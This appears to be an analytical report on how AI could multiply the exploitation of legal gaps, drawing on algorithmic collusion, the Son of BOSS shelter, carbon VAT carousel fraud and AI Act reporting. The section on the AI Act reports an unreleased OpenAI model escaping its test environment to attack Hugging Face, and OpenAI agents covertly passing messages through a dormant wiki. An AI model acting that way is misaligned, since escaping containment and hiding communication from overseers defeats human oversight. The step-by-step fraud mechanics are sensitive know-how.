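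The evidence comes from simulations, so it doesn't establish that real trading firms' algorithms are doing this. The kind of algorithm also matters. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that in a pricing game between two sellers, Q-learning programs reached prices above the competitive level, while two algorithms designed to do nearly as well as the best single choice in hindsight settled on competitive prices. A rule requiring such algorithms would avoid the question of intent. However, a two-seller game is much simpler than a stock market, and a firm that profits from holding back has no reason to switch voluntarily.

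Trading agents built on language models may coordinate in other ways. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes simulated auctions in which sellers run by language models colluded more when they could message each other, and some models colluded more than others. It also warns that agents running the same model may share its errors. If many firms used one model, their programs might hold back in the same situations without learning to watch each other.

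Regulators have done little so far about algorithms that learn. The SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. Its November 2026 proposal deals with who runs and pays for the audit trail. That month, India's National Stock Exchange tightened the rules on the fixed internet addresses that small investors' trading programs connect from, according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026). The change can help an exchange identify whose program sent an order, but it applies to both simple programs and ones that learn.

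Even a complete record of orders would be of limited use here, because a program that holds back leaves only orders that are smaller than they might have been, while a spoofer leaves thousands of cancelled ones. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) treats high profits as insufficient evidence of collusion and looks for programs that respond to a deviation by making it unprofitable. A regulator could test for this by running a firm's algorithm in a simulated market, making one trader buy more than usual and watching how the algorithm responds. The regulator would need the firm's software and would have to repeat the test whenever the program learned something new.

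## Tax shelters, and the choice between exact rules and broad standards

A rule fixes in advance what people may do, like a 55 mph speed limit. A standard leaves that judgement until after they act, like a duty to drive reasonably or the Indian exchange's warning to Jane Street about "large" positions. Tax law uses both, and many well-paid people search it for gaps, so it is a good place to compare the two.

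### What rules and standards cost

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argued that a rule usually costs more to write, because legislators have to work out the right answer before anyone acts. A standard costs more to use, because people have to guess how a court will apply it and the court has to work out the answer afterwards. The better choice depends mostly on how often the conduct occurs, since a rule is written once, while the extra cost of a standard recurs every time somebody has to interpret it.

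Suppose it costs $2 million to write a rule for a transaction, and each person who makes the transaction spends $1,000 on applying the rule. A standard costs $200,000 to write, but advice and disputes come to $10,000 a person. The total cost is the same at 200 people. If 50 people make the transaction, the standard is cheaper ($0.7 million against $2.05 million), and if 1,000 do, the rule is cheaper ($3 million against $10.2 million).

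This assumes that the rule lasts. If people keep finding gaps in it and each new version costs another $2 million, the standard becomes cheaper for a group of 1,000 people once the rule needs a fifth version. The government also loses tax during each exposure window. A standard needs no new version, because a judge can apply "reasonable" to a trick that nobody had thought of when the law passed.

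But faster searching can also make a standard more expensive. Suppose AI systems let 5,000 people attempt the transaction instead of 1,000. The standard would then cost $50.2 million, and legislators could write the rule 22 times for less. Whether the rule or the standard costs less therefore depends on whether AI copies mainly find new gaps in the rule or increase the number of doubtful transactions. It also depends on how similar those transactions are, since one court decision can settle a thousand cases only if they are alike.

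### How Son of BOSS produced a loss

When someone sells an asset, the tax authority compares the price with the asset's basis, which is roughly what the seller paid for it. If the price is below the basis, the seller has a loss, which can offset gains made elsewhere. The Son of BOSS tax shelter (BOSS stands for "bond and option sales strategies") gave wealthy Americans a high basis that they had not paid for.

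Suppose the owner of a business sold it in 1999 for a $10 million gain and owed 20% tax, or $2 million. She bought an option from a bank for $10 million and sold the same bank an almost identical option for $9.9 million. The two nearly cancelled out, so she paid only the $100,000 difference. She then transferred both options to a partnership.

The option she bought was an asset, so it added $10 million to the basis of her share in the partnership. The option she sold was an obligation, which the partnership took over. When a partnership takes over a partner's ordinary debt, the partner's basis falls by the same amount. That would have left her basis at $100,000. The promoters argued that the obligation didn't count as a debt, because the bank might never have a claim. On that view her basis stayed at $10 million. She left the partnership with $100,000, reported a loss of $9.9 million and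 saved $1.98 million in tax.

The real cases looked much like this. Judge Williams described three brothers who had made over $40 million by selling their cable business in 1999. Each brother used his own company to buy a euro option for $15,000,020 and sell another for $14,850,018, paying the difference of $150,002. Together they invested $450,000 and claimed more than $40 million in tax losses, which the court rejected in 2007.

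In a second version, the client borrowed $3 million at an inflated interest rate, under an agreement that stated the principal as only $2 million. She put the $3 million into a partnership, which took over the loan. Her basis rose by $3 million and fell by $2 million, leaving $1 million of basis that had cost her nothing.

Both examples appear, with slightly different numbers, in the IRS's *Tax Avoidance Using Artificially High Basis* (2000), better known as Notice 2000-44. The IRS, the US federal tax authority, condemned them without a new law, relying on a standard courts had used since at least 1935 that a loss counts only if it is genuine. So a standard covered Son of BOSS before anyone sold it, and the scheme still spread.

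### Selling one design many times

IRS commissioner Mark Everson said that "leading law firms, accounting firms and investment banks" had developed and marketed the tax shelters (IRS, 2004). They sold versions under names such as COBRA, BLISS and the Short Option Strategy. The accounting firm KPMG told a Senate committee in 2003 that it no longer offered aggressive strategies "specifically designed to be sold to multiple clients."

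Designing the scheme was expensive, but selling it to another client took little more than new paperwork. That paperwork included an opinion letter, in which a lawyer stated that the scheme would probably stand up in court. A client could show the letter to the IRS to argue against a penalty. The law firm Jenkens & Gilchrist admitted issuing fraudulent opinion letters, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The IRS estimated that the firm's shelters had 1,400 investors, according to Accounting Today's *Dallas Law Firm to Pay $76M IRS Penalty, Close Doors*. An indictment alleged that the firm's former head of tax, Paul Daugerdas, earned $95.7 million in fees over four years, according to the ABA Journal's *Three Ex-Jenkens Partners Indicted for Work on Questionable Tax Shelters*. A jury later convicted him.

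IRS officials believed that promoters devised Son of BOSS to get around a notice of 27 December 1999 against an earlier shelter, BOSS. But the brothers' purchases in 1999 suggest that at least one version was on sale before then, so the promoters may have moved clients to a variant they already had.

### Noticing, agreeing and enforcing

According to *The Settlement Initiative for Investors in a Variety of Bond and Option* (2006), a report by the IRS's auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS first learned of the scheme from irregularities in its examinations and from a confidential informant. Its normal screening looked at returns one at a time, where the losses were hard to see. Partnerships hid where the losses came from, and some clients reported them as a reduction in sales or an increase in the cost of goods. Some promoters also advised clients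 to run both the real gain and the false loss through a trust and report only the small difference, which the IRS warned could be a crime.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the method and agreeing that it was abusive | 1999 or earlier to August 2000 | At least eight months |
| Noticing who had used it | August 2000 to spring 2004, and later | Nearly four years |
| Agreeing on terms with the buyers | 5 May to 21 June 2004 | Under seven weeks |
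| Enforcing against buyers who settled | June 2004 to mid-2005 | About a year |
| Enforcing against the others | Until at least 2012 | About eight years |

The IRS could settle its position quickly because it needed nobody else's consent to publish a notice. The notice also seems to have curbed new sales, since the IRS dates the marketing to the late 1990s and 2000. But people who had already claimed the losses kept the money until the IRS found them.

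Most of the delay came from identifying the buyers. The IRS investigated 36 promoters to get their client lists, and some resisted. On 14 May 2004, 45 months after the notice, a court ordered Jenkens & Gilchrist to identify its clients, according to the Justice Department's *Jenkens & Gilchrist Ordered to Disclose Client Identities and Produce Client Files* (2004). In the 90 days before it offered to settle, the IRS discovered at least 500 transactions.

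The settlement required buyers to give up all the claimed losses and pay interest, plus a penalty of 10% or 20% unless they had already disclosed the transaction. More than 1,500 taxpayers applied by the deadline (IRS, *Strong Response to “Son of Boss” Settlement Initiative*, 2004). By March 2005, just over 1,800 were participating, and the typical payment was almost $1 million (IRS, 2005). By July the agency had collected over $3.7 billion, and about 750 taxpayers remained outside the settlement (IRS, *Robust Response for Executive Stock Option Initiative*, 2005). The settlement eventually brought in about $4 billion (Financial Advisor, *Tax Problems Plague Son of Boss Participants*), less than two thirds of the more than $6 billion in unpaid tax that the IRS had estimated before interest and penalties.

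The settlement was very efficient to administer but less impressive as a deterrent. The IRS spent about $36 million on it, or roughly a cent for each dollar collected. In 41 settled cases that TIGTA examined, investors repaid $80.7 million in tax and $4.1 million in penalties, after spending $17.2 million on fees. That is 21 cents in fees and 5 cents in penalties for each dollar of tax saved. Setting aside interest, which mostly pays for the use of the money, a buyer who expected these terms would still profit on average unless the chance of being caught was above about 75%. At the 40% penalty that the IRS imposed on people who refused to settle, that threshold is about 56%. These are rough estimates because the 41 cases weren't a random sample.

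Across 1,958 tax returns, the IRS took an average of 877 days to assess the tax even after it had identified the investor, and for about 488 of those days nobody had begun examining the return. The true average is longer, because 369 examinations were still open when the auditors' count ended. The IRS normally has three years from the filing of a return to assess more tax. By July 2005 it had run out of time on 71 returns and lost the chance to collect $21.9 million.

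The courts made that problem worse. The IRS argued that it had six years, the limit that applies when people leave out a large part of their income. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled five to four in Home Concrete, a Son of BOSS case, that overstating a basis is not the same as leaving out income. Congress changed the rule in 2015, about 15 years after sales of the shelter had ended.

### Making people disclose schemes

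If noticing is the slowest stage, governments can require people to report schemes. In 2000 the IRS made Son of BOSS a "listed transaction", so anyone who took part in it, or in anything "substantially similar", had to report it. The description of the transaction is an exact rule and "substantially similar" is a standard that requires judgement, so a promoter doesn't automatically escape by changing one step.

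The duty to disclose was weak at first. *The Internal Revenue Service Provided Interim Guidance*, an official review, found that the IRS had lacked meaningful penalties for people who failed to disclose. The American Jobs Creation Act of October 2004 added one and gave the IRS at least a year to assess the tax after someone belatedly disclosed a listed transaction. TIGTA thought a year was too short, given the 877 days. The IRS answered that it had deliberately delayed the Son of BOSS cases to develop its arguments and that they were not typical. That is a fair point about the average, but a similarly complex scheme would probably take about as long. California allowed its own tax officials eight years. In 2011 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that problems with disclosure remained.

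Since August 2004 the UK has required promoters to report many kinds of tax scheme within days of offering them. The tax authority, HMRC, issues a number that clients put on their returns, so one report can reveal both the method and the buyers. This is a much better design than going to court to get client lists, but it depends on promoters being honest about what they sell.

A disclosure duty also depends on there being a promoter, and it works well when hundreds of clients go through one firm. If a client's own AI system designed a slightly different scheme for her alone, nobody would hold a list of clients, and she would have the least reason of anyone to report it. Governments could put the duty on AI providers instead, but then a person's questions about tax would no longer be private. The tax authority would also receive far more reports, many of them about ordinary planning, and would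 have to sort them with the same staff.

### Changing the law backwards

If the government can cancel a benefit retroactively, finding a gap in the law quickly is worth much less. A clear American example began in October 1986, when Congress allowed estates a tax deduction for selling shares to an employee share-ownership plan. The law did not require the dead person to have owned the shares. Seven weeks later, an executor named Jerry Carlton bought $11.2 million of shares in the telephone company MCI for an estate. Two days later he sold them to MCI's employee plan for $631,000 less, which cut the estate's tax by about $2.5 million.

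The IRS announced in January 1987 that it would not accept such claims, and that December Congress rewrote the provision retroactively to its original date. Legislators had expected the deduction to cost $300 million, then learned it might cost $7 billion. In 1994 the Supreme Court upheld the change against Carlton, who had done what the text allowed. The gap had stayed open for many months, but people gained nothing from it in the end.

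Retroactive action against the Son of BOSS tax shelter had mixed results. In 2003 the Treasury issued a regulation on liabilities that partnerships take over and applied it back to October 1999. A federal appeals court in Chicago accepted the retroactive application in 2008, but a district court in Texas had rejected it in 2006. Congress had more success with interest on unpaid tax. The law had generally suspended this interest from 18 months after a return was filed until October 2004. In 2005 Congress made interest on abusive shelters run from the filing date, according to the IRS. Someone who had used such a shelter and filed in April 2000 therefore owed about three more years of interest.

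A milder version is to announce a change and apply it from the date of the announcement, or from shortly before. In February 2012 the UK Treasury did this to a scheme that Barclays had disclosed, applying the change from about three months earlier. The time needed to draft and pass a law then no longer extends the period in which people can exploit the gap. The government still has to notice the gap and find the people who owe the money.

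### General tests of purpose

A third approach is to write the standard into law, as Congress did in March 2010 with the economic-substance test, which courts had applied in varying forms. Where the test is relevant, a transaction passes only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than tax. Son of BOSS would fail both parts. The penalty for failing is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts, and relying on a lawyer's opinion is no defence. The rule on lawyers' opinions may matter most, because the opinion letter was much of what the promoters were selling.

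The IRS has used the statute cautiously. Until 2022, examiners needed a senior executive's approval to invoke it. In 2023, more than 13 years after Congress passed the statute, a federal district court applied it against the telecommunications company Liberty Global. Fear of a penalty can deter people without many cases, so rare use doesn't show whether the law has worked.

The UK's general anti-abuse rule of July 2013 is a standard despite its name. It covers only abusive arrangements, meaning those that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". A judge who dislikes a scheme must still let it stand if a sensible person could defend it. One of the warning signs listed in the rule is a tax loss much larger than the economic loss, which describes Son of BOSS. HMRC must ask an independent panel for its opinion before using the rule.

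The panel published its first opinion in 2017, ruling against a taxpayer over a scheme that paid employees in gold bullion. The four-year wait was long, but HMRC first had to wait for people to enter schemes, file returns and go through an inquiry. Most later opinions have also gone against taxpayers, and many concern similar ways of disguising pay. This suggests that HMRC refers only strong cases, so the opinions show little about where the limit lies.

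### Certainty and equal treatment

The main objection to standards and retroactive laws is that people should be able to find out what they owe before they act. In December 1986, Carlton could read only the statute then in force, not the one that Congress passed a year later. Kaplow's analysis supports the objection on economic grounds, because people are more likely to follow the law if they can cheaply find out what it requires. A company that fears a 40% penalty may abandon an honest reorganisation because its lawyers can't promise that a court will find a business purpose.

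Defenders reply that these tests mostly threaten people who had good reason to know what they were buying. Somebody who pays $150,000 for a $15 million loss isn't confused about the law. This argument is convincing for extreme cases, which is why the UK limited its test to them. But a test that catches only extreme schemes leaves milder ones to the ordinary rules, where the search for gaps continues. Making the test broader would catch more of them, but it would also make the test less predictable.

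Another objection is that officials decide when to invoke a standard, so similar people may be treated differently. In the Son of BOSS cases, people who had done much the same thing paid no penalty or a penalty of 10%, 20% or 40%, depending on whether they had disclosed the scheme or settled, and 71 returns escaped because the IRS acted too late. The IRS also denied these taxpayers its usual internal appeal. Publishing decisions and using an independent panel reduce this problem but slow down each case.

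Exact rules also treat people unequally in practice. Only people with large gains and expensive advisers could use Son of BOSS, while employees had tax withheld from their wages. If AI makes such advice nearly free, more people will be able to use the gaps, which is fairer in one sense but will cost the government much more.

### What AI systems can find in legal texts

In 2017 some Australian politicians began to discover that they were also citizens of other countries. The constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, so the gap between law and practice had gone largely unnoticed for up to 116 years. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, and sorting out the consequences took about 18 months. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) uses this case to define a kind of legal flaw that causes serious disruption as soon as somebody points it out and takes weeks or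 months to correct.

Researchers tested whether AI models could find flaws in legislation. Volunteer lawyers took real legislation on subjects such as food safety, privacy and copyright and made small, plausible changes that broke it. In one case, slightly narrower definitions legalized conduct the act was meant to prohibit. Each test case took a lawyer three to ten hours to make. The models received both versions and had to explain what had gone wrong and why it mattered. Another model marked the answers, and its marks matched human lawyers' marks on all 25 answers used to check it.

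| Model | Puzzles solved | Margin (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.0% | ± 13.5 points |
| o3 | 6.7% | ± 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.2% | ± 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.3% | ± 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.2% | ± 3.4 |
| o4-mini | 1.9% | ± 2.8 |

The error margins are so wide that the ranking means little. The paper describes the scores as well below what human experts would achieve but gives no measured human score. The lawyers shortened the acts to the relevant parts, which makes the puzzles easier than real law. But each puzzle had only one accepted answer, so a model that found a different real flaw got no credit.

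A 10% success rate could still be useful to someone with many copies, since 22 independent attempts would have a 90% chance of finding the flaw. But copies of a model miss many of the same flaws, and the average score doesn't show whether a model always solves the same tenth of the puzzles. The person running them would also have to tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, translated by hand about a dozen laws and legal principles from the US, the EU, the Netherlands and elsewhere into a programming language for logical rules. They then used a search program to try different ways for a company with a valuable patent to set up subsidiaries, license the patent and claim deductions. The business earned the same revenue however it was organised, so a large difference in after-tax profit between arrangements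 pointed to a gap.

The most profitable plans relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law about 2.9 times per plan, compared with 0.6 or less in the other groups. A second program then looked for what the profitable plans had in common. It found a structure in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the other companies. This is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020.

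The search rediscovered a famous scheme, but people had chosen the laws it searched because the scheme involved them, so the result is not evidence that the method can find unknown gaps. Some of the reported scores also seem to be mislabelled. They are consistent only if the program's description caught about 67% of the avoidance plans and about 83% of the plans it flagged were really avoidance plans. The biggest obstacle was that language models could not translate the law reliably enough.

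Both studies date from 2025, and the models in the first are now well over a year old. AI systems have since become much better at finding software flaws, and finding legal gaps takes some of the same skills, such as following a definition through hundreds of pages. But a copy can check a software flaw within seconds by seeing whether the program crashes. Checking a legal gap properly requires persuading a court, and Son of BOSS was in court for years. Progress on law could therefore be slower, and the 2025 scores are a poor guide to how well AI systems now find legal gaps.

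### Searching a bill before it becomes law

Legislators can run the same search first. Sadler and Sherburn told their models to act as reviewers for the office that drafts Australian legislation, and Fratrič and colleagues propose that governments or outside groups publicly test every new law. A reviewer looking for the cheapest way to claim the 1986 deduction would have had a fair chance of noticing that an estate could buy the shares first.

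If a model flags 50 possible gaps in a bill and a lawyer needs three hours to check each one, the review takes 150 hours, a small expense next to a gap that could cost billions. Drafters can also correct the text before anyone relies on it, an advantage that software maintainers lack.

Legislators often agree on amendments in the last hours before a vote, when nobody has time to check them. They also create some gaps deliberately, to favour somebody. The Double Irish depended on how the laws of several countries interacted, so no single parliament could have removed all of it. Ireland closed its part to new companies in 2015 but let existing users continue until the end of 2020. Other schemes move to a country that hasn't acted yet.

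The search for gaps also has to continue after a law passes, because newer models may find some that today's models miss, as newer models found flaws in Firefox that earlier ones had missed. A government could repeat the check with each new generation of models, but each repair would then need another law.

### Cheaper standards

AI might also lower the cost of applying a standard. A model could compare a transaction with thousands of decided cases, write a first draft of the reasoning and pick out the few points in dispute. If this cut the cost in the earlier example from $10,000 a person to $2,000, while the rule still cost $1,000, the standard would be cheaper for up to 1,800 people instead of 200. Taxpayers could also ask a model how a court would probably see their plans, which would answer part of the objection about certainty.

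However, a model that gives reliable answers in advance starts to work like a rule. Suppose the tax authority publishes one, promises to accept its answers, and it wrongly approves one abusive scheme in 1,000. A promoter whose AI copies submit 5,000 variants has a 99% chance of getting at least one approved, and can then sell it to everybody. The authority would do better to treat the model's answers as advice that a person can overrule, limit how many variants each taxpayer may submit, and look closely at anyone who asks hundreds of times. This brings back some of the uncertainty, and people still have to judge the hard cases. Taxpayers are entitled to reasons they can challenge, so officials would also have to understand and defend any decision a model drafted for them.

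## Carbon-trading VAT fraud that moved from country to country in Europe

Everyone who bought a Son of BOSS shelter owed tax to the same government, so one IRS notice covered them all. A scheme that works in many countries is harder to stop, because people can move it to a country that hasn't acted yet. Economists and lawyers use the term regulatory arbitrage for moving an activity to wherever the rules are weakest or not yet changed. It is often legal, as when a company puts its headquarters in a low-tax country. The people who stole billions of euros through Europe's carbon market between 2008 and 2010 were committing a crime, but they chose countries in much the same way.

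### How one chain of trades takes the tax

The EU makes power stations and factories hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and companies can buy and sell these permits. In a domestic sale, the seller adds value-added tax (VAT) to the price and passes it to the government, and a business buyer claims it back. When the two businesses are in different EU countries, the seller adds no VAT. The buyer declares the tax and deducts it in the same return, so no tax changes hands.

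Suppose a French trader buys 100,000 permits from a Dutch company at €12.50 each, or €1.25 million, with no VAT. To sell them quickly, he charges a French broker only €12.30 each. The broker pays €1.23 million plus 20% VAT of €246,000. The trader should pass the €246,000 on to the French government, but he closes his company and vanishes, keeping €226,000 after his small loss on the price. The broker then sells the permits abroad without VAT and claims back the €246,000 it paid, which the government refunds even though it never received the money.

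If the foreign buyer is the original Dutch company, the permits can go round again, which is why investigators call this a carousel. At one circuit a day, the trader would collect about €13.6 million in 60 trading days. Baert (2026) notes in *Targeting VAT fraud* that tax authorities often work from monthly or quarterly data, so the traders have gone by the time the data look odd. Groups also add intermediate companies to lengthen the chain. Some are honest businesses that don't know they are part of a fraud, so an investigator can't assume that the broker was guilty.

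Criminals had already used this method with computer chips and mobile phones, which are valuable and easy to move. Permits suited it better because they did not have to be transported. Rafael Rondelez of Europol, the EU's police agency, said in Green Left's *Europe* (2010) that with earlier goods "you had to prove that goods were really being transported." Permits changed hands electronically in minutes, so a group could complete more circuits with the same money, and inspectors had no lorries or warehouses to check.

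### From one country to the next

| Date | Trading and national action | Joint European action |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2008 | Several trading platforms saw an unprecedented rise in volume | |
| May 2009 | Volume peaked, with several hundred million permits traded in countries such as France and Denmark | |
| June 2009 | France stopped charging VAT on permits | |
| 31 July 2009 | The UK stopped charging VAT on permits | |
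| 29 September 2009 | | The European Commission proposed a joint measure |
| 2 December 2009 | | Finance ministers agreed on a draft |
| By 9 December 2009 | The Netherlands and Spain had also changed their rules | |
| 16 March 2010 | | Ministers adopted the directive |
| 8 April 2010 | Ireland applied it | |
| 1 July 2010 | Germany applied it | |
| Late 2010 | Italy's power exchange halted permit trading | |

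France and the UK lost very little revenue by dropping VAT on carbon credits, since most buyers would have claimed it back, and missing traders could no longer collect the tax and keep it. According to Europol's *Carbon Credit fraud causes more than 5 billion euros damage* (2009), trading fell by up to 90% in the countries that had changed their rules.

Italy provides the clearest sign that the fraud moved. KUNA's *EU Losses 5 Bln Euros Due To VAT-Fraud In Carbon Credits* reports that Italian authorities raided about 150 companies on 17 December 2010, a few weeks after the exchange stopped trading. By then France had been closed to the fraud for 18 months. A few governments also told the Commission that permit fraud had shifted to other countries. This evidence doesn't prove that the same people moved, and some gangs probably worked in several countries from the start.

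Nobody seems to have measured how long the fraud took to move to a new country, but it was probably weeks at most. A group needed a company there with a VAT number, and could register one in advance or use a legitimate firm's number without its knowledge. The permits could arrive the same day.

### How firm Europol's estimates are

Europol put the loss at about €5 billion over 18 months and estimated that fraud made up as much as 90% of trading in some countries. Its announcement did not explain how it reached either figure. EUobserver misreported the 90% at the time as a share of the whole market.

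The two numbers are at least compatible. At a 20% VAT rate, €5 billion of missing tax implies about €25 billion of sales by missing traders. Europol valued the market at about €90 billion a year, or €135 billion over 18 months, so those sales would be a little under a fifth of the market. If each chain had three trades, fraudulent chains would account for more than half. The fall in volume after the tax changes also suggests a high share, but it may overstate the fraud because honest brokers also lost the business that fraudsters had brought them.

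Later estimates of the loss are mostly higher. Proto Thema's *How the pollution rights scam of the century was set up* (2024) puts the loss at €1.6 billion in France alone and suggests that the European total was quite possibly twice Europol's, without explaining the calculation. KUNA reported a €5 billion loss for 2010, but this was probably the 2009 estimate repeated. Police cases involved much smaller sums. British arrests in August 2009 were over a suspected £38 million fraud, according to Reuters' *Europol expects more arrests in carbon fraud probe* (2009), and raids in Britain and Germany in April 2010 were over about €180 million, according to EUobserver. It is safest to treat €5 billion as the right order of magnitude.

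### Why governments needed each other's consent

EU countries share one set of VAT rules, under which the seller normally owes the tax. The standard defence against missing traders is the reverse charge, which makes the buyer account for the tax on domestic sales as well. The seller never collects the VAT, so they can't disappear with it. But a country had to request an exception to use the reverse charge this way. The Commission could take up to eight months to propose one, and then every member government had to agree.

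The consent requirement existed because a reverse charge in one country can push fraud into its neighbours, and because companies that trade across borders have to keep separate accounts for each variation.

The joint procedure worked fairly quickly for permits. EUbusiness' *Commission proposal on temporary measures for a consistent response to carousel fraud* (2009) describes the September proposal, and ministers adopted the directive 168 days later. Parliament, which only had to give an opinion, supported the change by 506 votes to 26. Still, ministers adopted the directive about ten months after trading peaked. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2010/23/EU* (2010) also allowed countries to use the reverse charge but did not require it. Italy had been allowed to use it for about eight months when its exchange stopped trading.

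Suppose ten countries have the same gap, the fraud operates in one at a time, and each country needs three months to change its rules after the fraud arrives. If every country waits for the fraud to arrive, it lasts 30 months. If they spend ten months agreeing on a change that takes effect everywhere at once, it lasts ten. If the other nine copy the first within three months of its change, it lasts six. So countries can end the fraud sooner by copying each other than by negotiating a formal agreement, provided they all do it. Several European governments adopted the reverse charge as a precaution. The European Commission's *On the effects of Articles 199a and 199b of Council Directive 2006/112/EC* (2018) suggests this is partly why the fraud did not reach others.

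### The fraud in other goods

In December 2009 Europol warned that the fraudsters might move on to gas and electricity. At least one government later reported a shift from permits to electricity. The Commission's proposal had covered certain goods as well as permits, but ministers approved only the part about permits. In July 2013, nearly four years after the proposal, they added phones, chips, gas, electricity, laptops, cereals and metals to the list.

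The list specifies exactly which goods the reverse charge can cover, and people found goods just outside it to use for fraud. After countries applied the reverse charge to phones, tablets and laptops, some saw fraud in cameras, monitors and printer cartridges. One country found fraud in flour and vegetable oils, possibly because it had applied the reverse charge to grain. Governments were evenly split on whether fraud had moved to other goods. The Commission concluded that it had, often with the same traders, based on countries' repeated requests for permission to cover products closely related to those on the list.

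Also in July 2013, ministers created a quick reaction mechanism for fraud in goods that weren't on the list. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2013/42/EU* (2013), a government can notify the Commission of a "sudden and massive" fraud. Once the Commission has the information it needs, it has a month to object. If it doesn't object, the country can apply the reverse charge for up to nine months while it seeks a longer exception. Had the mechanism existed in January 2009, a government that gave notice then could have acted by about March, two months before permit trading peaked.

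No country has ever used the mechanism. One government told the Commission that a fraud can hardly meet both conditions, because it is hard to prove massive when it has just begun, and it is no longer sudden by the time massive losses can be proved. In January 2009 a government would have had unusual trading volumes but little proof of loss. The ministers had agreed in advance on the remedy and who could apply it, but they required evidence that usually becomes available too late.

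Countries also had to keep a reverse charge on listed goods for at least two years, but the permission to use one was due to expire at the end of 2018. In 2017, a few countries that had just discovered new frauds therefore had to go back to the slow procedure.

The reverse charge seems to work where countries apply it. Governments reported that fraud in the covered goods fell sharply or disappeared, and the academic studies Baert cites also find an effect. But Baert gives estimates that missing-trader fraud still costs €12.5 billion to €32.8 billion a year across the EU. Even the low figure is more than twice what Europol thought the permit fraud had cost in 18 months.

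The underlying gap is that sales between countries are VAT-free. In 2017 the Commission proposed to end this by having the seller's country collect the tax and pass it to the buyer's country. The plan needed governments to trust each other to collect and hand over the money. It never won enough support, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Governments have extended the temporary reverse charge three times, most recently to 31 December 2026. Many countries have instead tried to detect fraud sooner by making companies report sales almost as they happen. According to Baert, such reporting brought in an extra €19 billion to €28 billion of VAT between 2014 and 2019.

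### Did European reporting rules cover OpenAI's unreleased model?

The VAT list left out goods similar to those on it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face raised a similar question about what a rule covers, because the EU's AI Act may not require a report about the unreleased OpenAI model that carried out most of the attack.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting duty. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the duty in Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, so it seems that the exclusion applies and the duty does not. Küsters calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

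Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who disagrees. The Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but it considers the Act applicable once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as it says happened with Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* adds that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. That phrase most naturally describes a planned trial, so it doesn't fit an unintended escape well. The exemption's purpose supports the official's argument better than its wording does, because there is little reason to regulate a test that affects nobody outside the laboratory, but this test did affect people outside it.

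The Commission may be able to avoid the question. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed people, that officials could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, also took part in the July tests, so OpenAI might have owed a report on that model's role even under the narrow reading. No court has ruled on any of this. The same people said the Commission was planning formal proceedings by January 2027 at the latest, but its spokesperson confirmed only requests for information.

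The Commission did hear about the attack. Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before their incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The legal dispute is about whether a company must report, how soon, and whether the Commission can fine it for failing to. Fines can reach 3% of annual turnover. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, after the attack, which may give OpenAI another defence.

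Voluntary reports have left officials with an incomplete view of AI incidents. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed reports as required, but that her staff had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies don't always know what their agents are doing. In a separate case, outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had spent two months using a dormant German wiki to pass messages. OpenAI filed a report on that case, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but the Commission wouldn't say when.

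Küsters suggests that the Commission clarify the duty through its code of practice for AI developers, guidance, or a dedicated reporting mechanism. He points out that aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft. Changing the code would probably be much faster than amending the Act, but signing it is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. A developer that hasn't could avoid the fix, as countries could by not adopting the optional reverse charge.

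There is no evidence that OpenAI kept the model internal to avoid reporting. But if the duty begins at release, a company can use a very capable model internally for months without having to report on it. A duty that begins when a model leaves its test environment would prevent this without covering contained tests, although the company would still have to notice the escape.

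## Inspection when AI multiplies applications, claims and court filings

Tax offices, insurers, courts and grant agencies usually receive far more filings than their staff can examine closely, whereas the European Commission received too few incident reports. They check some filings and rely on the fear of a check to keep the rest honest. AI makes filings much less work to produce, as it did bug reports for curl and spam pages for Google, but it doesn't give these institutions more inspectors.

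### How a few checks deter

Cheating pays when the gain is larger than the chance of getting caught times the penalty, where the penalty includes repaying the gain. Suppose a false refund claim brings in $500, and an agency examines 1,000 of the 20,000 claims it receives a year, chosen at random. A cheat has a 5% chance of getting caught, so with any penalty above $10,000 the false claim loses money on average. If the agency receives 200,000 claims and still examines 1,000, the chance falls to 0.5%, and the penalty has to rise to $100,000 to deter cheating equally well.

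Agencies often can't raise penalties that far. Someone who could never pay $100,000 has little more to fear from a $100,000 fine than from a $10,000 one, and a court may refuse to enforce the larger fine over a $500 claim. Some of the people caught will have made honest mistakes.

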